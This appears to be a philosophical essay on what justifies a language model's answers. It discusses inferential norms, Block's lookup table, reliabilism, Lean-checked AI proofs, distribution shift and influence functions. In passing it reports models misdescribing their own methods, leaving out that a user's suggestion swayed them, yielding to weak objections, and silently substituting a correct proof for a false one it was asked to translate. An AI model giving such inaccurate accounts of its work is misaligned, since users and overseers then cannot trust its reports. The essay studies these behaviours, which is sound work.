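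Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, explains that a claim gets its content from three kinds of relation to other claims. For 17 × 24 = 408 they would include the following:

- *What follows from it.* The speaker is also committed to 408 ÷ 24 = 17 and, since one more 17 makes 425, to 17 × 25 = 425. These commitments hold whether or not the speaker has thought of them.
- *What supports it.* 340 + 68 would entitle the speaker to the claim, and so would a working calculator.
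- *What it rules out.* Nobody can be entitled both to this claim and to 17 × 24 = 418.

Suppose a model tells a user that 17 × 25 is 435. Later in the conversation it says that 17 × 24 is 408, so 17 boxes at £24 each cost £408, or £367.20 with a 10% discount. The user points out that the two products should differ by 17 but differ by 27. The model is then no longer entitled to hold both claims, even though one of them is true.

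The model could repair its position by recalculating 17 × 25 as 425 and withdrawing the 435. It could also support 408 another way, such as 240 + 168. If it withdrew the 408 instead, it would also have to withdraw the £408 and the £367.20. A model that wrote "You're right, it's 418" but left the bill unchanged would have withdrawn the 408 in words only.

A user who says "my brother says it's 418" also challenges the model, but gives it little reason to back down. A speaker who keeps proper score would recheck the 340 and 68, find nothing wrong and stand by 408. One could therefore test a model with both good and bad objections, checking whether it withdraws a claim only when the objection is good and whether it then corrects everything that depended on that claim.

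Muhammad tried something similar in November 2025, in a single conversation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude opposed a ban, partly because such companions can provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad asked it to suppose that long-term studies had found that the companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude agreed that this would conflict with what it had said and would make a ban more defensible, but it never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that Claude talked about revising its commitments but didn't revise them.

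The example doesn't show much. The studies were imaginary, so "if the data showed this, I would change my mind" was a reasonable reply that a careful person might also have given. Muhammad concedes that the test is narrow and the standard strict. Arithmetic would make a better test because the objection can be real, for example that 17 × 25 is not 435.

### Do language models take part?

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no test of this kind could show that a model gives reasons, because humans do all the scorekeeping in any exchange with a language model. They decide whether an answer is correct and bear the responsibility for acting on it, and the answer has no standing until they take it up. In his view, a speaker can undertake a commitment only if others can challenge and sanction them and they bear the consequences. No behaviour can establish that a model is in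 this position, however capable it is, but he leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in it.

This makes standing more like a licence than a skill. A trainee may draft a flawless contract but have no authority to sign it. Fenoglio is surely right that a model that gets the bill wrong doesn't pay the difference, and that someone else has to answer for the mistake. But his third condition is too strong if it is meant to cover correctness. If a program uses a model's answer to charge a customer £418 for the boxes, the customer has paid £10 too much even if no human ever reads the figure.

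Fenoglio's argument also fits poorly with Brandom's idea that people create these statuses by treating one another as having them. Users already hold models to what they said earlier and demand that they justify it. Fenoglio would say that these users are only assessing text. But then his argument rests on sanctions and responsibility, and he needs to show separately why a speaker must be accountable for a sum before 340 + 68 can be their reason for it. Young children give reasons long before anyone penalizes them for their mistakes.

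Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that models can make assertions, but for a moral reason. When one person tells another something, the speaker considers the listener's purpose and tries to get things right for them, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. He argues that anyone who shows this respect in a joint activity is owed it in return. In his view, people don't owe it to present-day models, so the models can't show it and therefore can't assert that 17 × 24 is 408.

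Other philosophers reply with the example of an airport announcement. If an employee's words over a loudspeaker are an assertion, they see no reason to deny that the same words from a computer are one too, since passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari answers that the computer may pass on knowledge in a different way, perhaps as a reliable clock does. His argument can also be reversed, since someone convinced that a model does take its user's purposes into account could conclude that people owe it some respect.

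Whether or not models can assert things, 340 + 68 is a good reason for the answer 408. A textbook can't make assertions either, and its worked examples still justify their results. But if models can't assert, the reader has no one to vouch for the answer, which matters most when the reader can't check the reasons. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's theory to describe the danger that a text may claim more than its author is entitled to, and that readers then rely on the claim while the author never has to answer for it.

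A separate dispute is about whether a model's words mean anything. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued in the 1970s that the meaning of a person's words depends partly on other people. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) reports that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this idea to language models, whose words may refer because of their place in the community that wrote their training text. On that view, a model's "68" could refer to the number 68 regardless of the activations that produced it. The model's written working would then have meaning, but that wouldn't show that the model used it to reach its answer.

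Liapis and Panagopoulos focus more on how models affect the community. They cite an estimate that writers used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. People who read, reuse and imitate a model's output may gradually change their habits, although Liapis and Panagopoulos don't claim that the output has any authority of its own. Models are unlikely to change what people accept as the product of 17 and 24, but they could change what counts as an adequate explanation. The community would then judge models' reasons by a standard that models had helped to set, which is awkward for the practice view.

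Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think Brandom's theory suits language models well, because it explains meaning by the inferential links between sentences and doesn't require intentions or a mind. They see a source of norms in a common kind of training in which people compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to score answers from these comparisons by minimising

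loss = −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points more, it falls to 0.13. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores.

This brings human judgement into the model, but people can prefer an answer that the model isn't entitled to give. The formula includes only which answer people chose. If they tend to choose a confident explanation of 408 over a hesitant one, the model learns to sound confident, whether or not it has the support that confidence should imply.

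Lyre (2024) takes a middle position in *Understanding AI*. He holds that meaning comes in degrees and has three sources: the relations among a system's own states, its participation in a language community, and its causal contact with the world. He argues that models participate weakly in a language community, and that their participation grows as people include them in conversation, much as children grow into a language.

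A tool can be useful in a practice without taking part in it, as pocket calculators have been in everyday arithmetic for decades. A calculator can't respond when someone asks why the answer is 408 or points out that it has contradicted itself. A language model can respond to both, with varying success. If taking part means giving such responses, Lyre is right that models do so to a limited extent, which experiments could measure. Fenoglio thinks it means being answerable for those responses, and on that view no improvement in them would be enough.

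### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument against judging a speaker by its moves alone. In 1981 he imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation up to some length. It would talk as well as a person but would only be looking up stored replies.

Lyre notes that such a table would grow so fast that nobody could build one for ordinary conversation. If a user could choose among only 1,000 messages at each of ten turns, the machine would need replies for 10³⁰ conversations. But there are only 90 two-digit numbers, so a multiplication table of 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries would cover every pair. Each entry could include the correct working and replies to the most common objections. The table would return 408, with 340 and 68 as the working and a reply to the objection from the user's brother, but nobody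 would say that it had got 408 by adding 340 and 68.

Grzankowski (2024) argues in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* that cases like Blockhead show that how a system produces its answers matters, so researchers have to look inside. He borrows Fred Dretske's account of representation, in which an inner state represents something if it reliably goes along with that thing and the system came to use the state for that reason. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. An engineer gave the strip this job because its shape indicates the temperature. Training can give a state a job without an engineer's plan, by strengthening the state's effects because of what it indicates.

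Two small models illustrate the difference. One can finish a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John hands over some milk, correctly naming Mary as the recipient. Researchers found that it picks out the names, suppresses any that occur twice and writes the one that remains. Grzankowski regards this as pattern matching because nothing in the process reflects what giving is. The other model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Its activations contained a representation of the board, and when researchers changed the state of a square in that representation, the model's predictions changed to match the new position. Similarly, a stored 68 would meet Dretske's conditions only if training gave it its role because it indicates 68, and it still affects the answer for that reason.

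Defenders of the practice view can accept much of this. They can point out that someone who reads 408 in the table is as justified in accepting it as if the machine had calculated it, because whoever compiled the table did the sums. The reasons for the answer are real, but they belong to the compiler. People relied on printed tables for centuries on this basis.

They can also deny that people in the practice judge only answers. Teachers ask pupils to show their working, and they treat a pupil who copied it differently from one who did the sum. How a speaker arrived at a claim can therefore affect the score, and examining the model's internal processes may be one way to keep score properly. This is a good answer to Block, but it gives up the idea that nothing inside the model could matter. The shared practice would still determine what counts as grounds, but someone would have to examine the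 model's process to find out whether an answer has them.

### Two good reasons for the same answer

Appealing to norms raises a different difficulty when a speaker has more than one good reason. We can show that 17 × 24 is 408 by adding 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, which are 340 and 68, or by subtracting 17 from 17 × 25, which is 425. Both arguments are valid, and either one entitles a speaker who knows both to the answer. If a model writes out the first, the norms don't determine whether it used the second. This is an instance of Davidson's challenge to explain the difference between having a reason and acting for that reason.

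A user who only wants to check that 17 × 24 is 408 can rely on either argument, whichever method the model used. But knowing the method helps predict the model's answers to other problems, because a model that starts from 17 × 25 may go wrong on different problems from a model that adds partial products.

Brandom's framework also suggests a way to tell the two reasons apart. If a person bases her answer on 425 − 17, she should reconsider it when someone convinces her that 17 × 25 is not 425, but not when they question 17 × 4. Other people can observe which of these challenges would make her withdraw the answer. However, a speaker who knows both arguments could give up either one and keep the answer, because the other would still support it. To find out what a model would withdraw, one has to take a reason away and see whether the model keeps its answer, which is also how the process view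 would test for a cause.

Asking a person is usually a quicker way to learn their reason. Wittgensteinians often hold that a speaker's sincere statement of their reason settles what it was, unless there is some special ground for doubt. There is such a ground with language models, since Haiku described carrying the 1 when the evidence pointed to a different method. If a model says it added 340 and 68, a researcher should change the stored 68 in one run and the stored 425 in another, and see which change alters the answer.

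## The view that grounds lie in checking and track record

On this version of the practice view, the grounds for an answer are the checks it has passed or, if nobody has checked it, the past success of whatever produced it. Someone with a calculator can confirm a model's answer of 408 without knowing whether the model got it from 340 + 68 or from 425 − 17.

The view relies on a distinction between discovery and justification, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream is how he came up with the structure, but chemists accept the structure because it explains how benzene behaves.

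### Reliable processes

People can't check every answer they rely on. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today and is still there tomorrow, the next cup will probably be good too, but a lucky good cup from a bad machine doesn't make that likely.

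The example depends on the machine staying the same. But AI companies often replace their models, and the track record then belongs to a model people no longer use.

Identifying which process produced an answer is also hard. A user might judge Qwen3-8B's answer of 408 by the model's 76.3% success rate on two-digit multiplications. But the answer may also count as multiplying by a multiple of four, or as answering after the user has mentioned a brother's guess, and the model may have a different success rate for each. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Evidence about how the model works can help. If the model tends to copy numbers that users suggest, its record on questions without suggestions is the wrong one to use.

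Durán and Formanek adapted reliabilism to computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could go through. If people had to survey every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results. On their account, *computational reliabilism*, researchers are justified if the simulation is reliable, and four sources can show that it is:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements. Comparing a language model's products with a calculator's would be validation.
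- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers check whether models built on different assumptions agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill. Agreement between language models is weaker evidence, because they learn from much the same texts and may share mistakes.
- *A history of successes and failures.* Developers keep methods that have worked and drop those that haven't.
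- *Expert knowledge.* Experts choose the assumptions and know roughly what results to expect. Anyone who knows that 17 × 24 is near 400 will reject an answer of 4,080. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself.

Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, require a researcher who relies on a verification method to have reasons for thinking it reliable. Those reasons will depend on other methods, which need reasons in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends. Wittgenstein would answer that it ends in what people do when they calculate and check, but that takes the argument back to shared practice.

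Another objection is that a system can be accurate without giving anyone a good reason to believe it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs. It had to distinguish people with no criminal convictions from people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Durán treats its AUC of 0.954 as 95% accuracy, though AUC and accuracy are different measures. When the researchers retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

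Durán argues that nobody could be justified in calling someone a criminal on this basis, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network does not take into account. He therefore adds two kinds of indicator to technical performance: how well a system fits established science, and how well it stands up to scrutiny and debate.

A strict reliabilist could reply that if the network really were right about 95% of new faces, its verdicts would be evidence. The more serious problem is that the test gives little reason to expect that accuracy. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out differences in lighting and clothing, but nobody can list every way two sets of photographs might differ. Since no accepted theory connects facial features with convictions, a difference they missed is the more likely explanation for the test result. Scientific knowledge is useful here because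 it helps predict whether a system's accuracy will last.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats reliability as a reason that new evidence can overturn. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen doubts that existing accounts explain how opaque systems fit into the networks of trust among scientists.

### Proofs that a computer checks

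Durán points out that mathematicians can justify a result by surveying its proof, which seems to make all of this unnecessary in mathematics. But AI has begun to produce proofs that nobody can survey. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

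To prove that 17 × 24 = 408 in Lean, someone writes the statement and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. It would reject any proof that 17 × 24 = 418. The kernel receives only the proof, so the result is the same whether a mathematician wrote it, a model calculated it, or a model copied 408 from the user's brother and then found a proof to fit.

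In slides about Lean, its creator, Leonardo de Moura, remarks that without the verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. The kernel also works by strict rules, unlike the statistical model that wrote the proof, so using one program to check the other is less circular than it may seem. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis on this basis still relies on a process they have not surveyed in full, but that process is much simpler than Claude. Mathematicians already relied on one another in a similar way, because nobody can personally verify every result. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck".

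Once a checker has accepted a proof, how the proof was found matters little. An example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, copies of an unreleased OpenAI model working together, found that a smooth flow can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The company gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and passed useful ideas between the groups. The agents needed 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

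Nobody needs to read the 2.7 million messages to know that the theorem is true. The messages might show where the main idea came from, but the proof would be just as valid if the agents had found it by luck.

People can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof but have learned very little from its 166-page written version. This can happen with human proofs too. Slides from Lean (2026) recount that the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean, with only minor corrections, even though they did not fully understand it.

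### What the checker leaves open

A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes. Otherwise a model could name a theorem after a famous conjecture but prove only a trivial fact, such as 17 × 24 = 408.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical theory. Five outside physicists checked that the statement in its Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official statement of the problem rules out this weak kind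 of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. Lean's kernel can't settle that dispute, because it only checks that the theorem has been proved, and the dispute is over whether the theorem answers the original question.

The checker also doesn't vouch for an explanation in ordinary language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a false proof. The statement was that

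p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That can't be right, because at x = 0 the product is −1 while p(0) is 1. The researchers asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), neither of which is negative when x is at least −1, and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only that the "translation" had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

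Bastounis and colleagues explain that such a procedure revises the Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and never compares the proof with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the written version bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

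So the theorem's ground doesn't support the written proof. Likewise, a calculator result confirming the answer 408 doesn't support a reasoning trace containing the error 17 × 20 = 350.

### When only some of the results have been checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. About 42% of the main results came with Lean code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The company warned that results without Lean code might contain errors. A day later, it withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two used, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others.

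Three out of 722, or about 0.4%, isn't the model's error rate, because mathematicians had hardly begun to read the manuscripts. Counting manuscripts can also mislead because their errors aren't independent. One wrong sign invalidated three papers, and an error in a widely used result could invalidate far more.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results in OpenAI's AI-generated math manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into only 372 families of related results.

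A low success rate doesn't by itself make the published proofs less trustworthy, since a model might solve few problems and report that it couldn't solve the rest. But if it wrote confident false proofs for many of the problems it failed to solve, and OpenAI filtered those out, the trustworthiness of an unchecked manuscript would depend heavily on how good the filter was. Neither the success rate nor the filter affects how trustworthy a result with Lean code is.

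### Medical advice and forecasts

A proof checker cannot confirm that a patient's cough is caused by pneumonia, but *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) argues that a medical system's reliability gives people reason to trust its results without knowing how it works. Many scientific tools support this view, including AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. Melanie Mitchell writes in Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold seems to work although nobody knows which statistical associations it uses.

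A track record covers only past cases. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates the chance of forming a true belief from a model's output with the model's accuracy over the *relevant* set of situations, which may differ from the set the developers tested.

Suppose a model predicts from hospital notes whether a patient has pneumonia. The developers test it on 1,000 notes, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Doctors had often started treatment before finishing the notes, so antibiotics appear in 475 of the 500 notes for pneumonia patients and in 25 of the other 500. A model that predicts pneumonia when a note mentions antibiotics and no pneumonia otherwise gets 475 notes right in each group, or 95% overall.

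The company then offers the model to people at home with a cough, who haven't seen a doctor or taken antibiotics. Of the first 1,000 users, 100 have pneumonia. The model tells all 100 that they don't. A second model, which weighs the symptoms and is right about 95% of people with pneumonia and 95% of people without it, would have scored the same in the hospital test.

| Result | Model that looks for antibiotics | Model that weighs symptoms |
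|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hospital notes | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on people at home | 90% | 95% |
| Pneumonia cases found at home | 0 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

The first model is now useless, though its accuracy has fallen by only five points because most people with a cough don't have pneumonia. The company could not have foreseen this from the original score. The trace might not have helped either, since a model that relies on the antibiotics can still write about fever and shortness of breath, just as models swayed by a professor's opinion often wrote only about the question.

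This is the best argument for needing to know the process. Anyone who knew the model relied on antibiotics could have predicted that it would fail outside the hospital. Mitchell wants the right answer for the right reason, and this matters in practice here because the reason determines which new cases the model will get right.

Defenders of track record can reply that the company should have tested more widely. Deleting the antibiotics from the notes or running a trial with people at home would have exposed the problem, and neither test requires looking inside the model. This is a strong reply. A trial on the people who will use the system is necessary even when the model's process is known, because even the model that weighs symptoms could fail if a new virus caused different ones.

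But testers must think of a cue before they can delete it, and there may be thousands to choose from. Rare failures are also expensive to find by testing alone. If a model fails in one case out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.95

Evidence about the process can help testers decide what to test. If an attribution graph suggested that the word "antibiotics" drove the diagnosis, they could confirm it by deleting the word from just a few dozen notes.

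Even a well-tested system may be reliable only locally. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. A Danish hospital could not rely on the American record alone, although disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that Watson was wrong.

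Forecasts raise a further problem, because a single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound. People can instead check the model's calibration by seeing whether it rained on about 70 of the 100 occasions when the model gave a 70% chance. A weather model builds up such a record within months. For a model that forecasts wars or financial crises, this may take decades, and testing it on past events proves little if its training texts include the outcomes. Its record on other subjects is then weak support for its forecasts, and a user has more reason to ask what they are based on.

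### The texts a model learned from

Another proposal places the grounds in the texts the model learned from. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models have no justification of their own for what they write, but reliably transmit information whose basis people have already established. Kambhampati's view that models approximately retrieve answers from their training texts also suggests that the grounds lie in those texts.

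The proposal works well for many facts. If a model states that Austin is the capital of Texas, the support plausibly lies in the many texts that state this and in whatever their writers relied on. The proposal works less well for the Navier–Stokes proof, because no earlier text had established that the equations break down under a smooth force. The agents drew on human work, especially a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed for building singular flows out of infinitely many layers, but they can't merely have passed on the result.

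To find out which texts affected an answer, one could retrain the model without each of them in turn, but this would cost far too much for a large model. Researchers instead estimate the effect with *influence functions*. For a document d, the usual estimate is

influence(d) ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(d)

Here g(answer) lists the rate at which the answer's log probability changes as each of the model's weights increases, and g(d) is the same list for the document. H describes how sharply the training error curves around the current weights. Suppose a model has one weight, and raising it increases the log probability of "408" at a rate of 0.5 and that of the document at a rate of 0.4. If the curvature is 2, the influence is 0.5 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.1. The positive value means counting the document more heavily in training would have made "408" more likely.

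*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) applied the method to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical reasoning, they usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results, but they often showed how to solve such problems with formulas or code. The same documents also tended to influence the answers to different questions of the same type.

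This counts against a simple retrieval theory, in which a model gets 408 from a text that contains 17 × 24 = 408. It is compatible with a looser theory, in which the model imitates a procedure it has seen many times. The evidence is limited because the researchers could examine only a sample of the training text and the method relies on approximations. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested, partly because changes in a model's weights do not reliably predict changes in its behaviour.

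A text can influence an answer without supporting it, so even a perfect estimate of influence would identify a cause, not a justification. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian probably did so because of faulty training examples, but those examples did not justify answering in Russian. Similarly, a web page full of wrong sums might teach a model to drop the carried digit. If the model then answered 308 for 340 + 68, the page would have strongly influenced that wrong answer.

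A text can also support an answer without influencing it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues found that a document's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. A page that says "408 is the product of 17 and 24" supports the answer to 17 × 24 as well as any other page, but it may not have influenced the model's answer.

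Texts that teach a procedure are more like a teacher. A pupil can multiply because someone taught her, but her reason for answering 408 is that 340 + 68 = 408, and the lesson is not an additional premise. The quality of the lesson still matters to a reliabilist because it affects how often the pupil will be right.

A text justifies an answer for the user when it contains good support that the user can find. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found published papers containing solutions that the list's maintainer didn't know about. The announcement was wrong about who had solved the problems, but the papers still gave users what they needed, since anyone could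 read the proofs in them. It made no difference whether the model had learned from those papers in training or only found them in its search.

The dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof concerns where the proof came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, the two mathematicians may deserve more of the credit, but that wouldn't change how certain the proof is.
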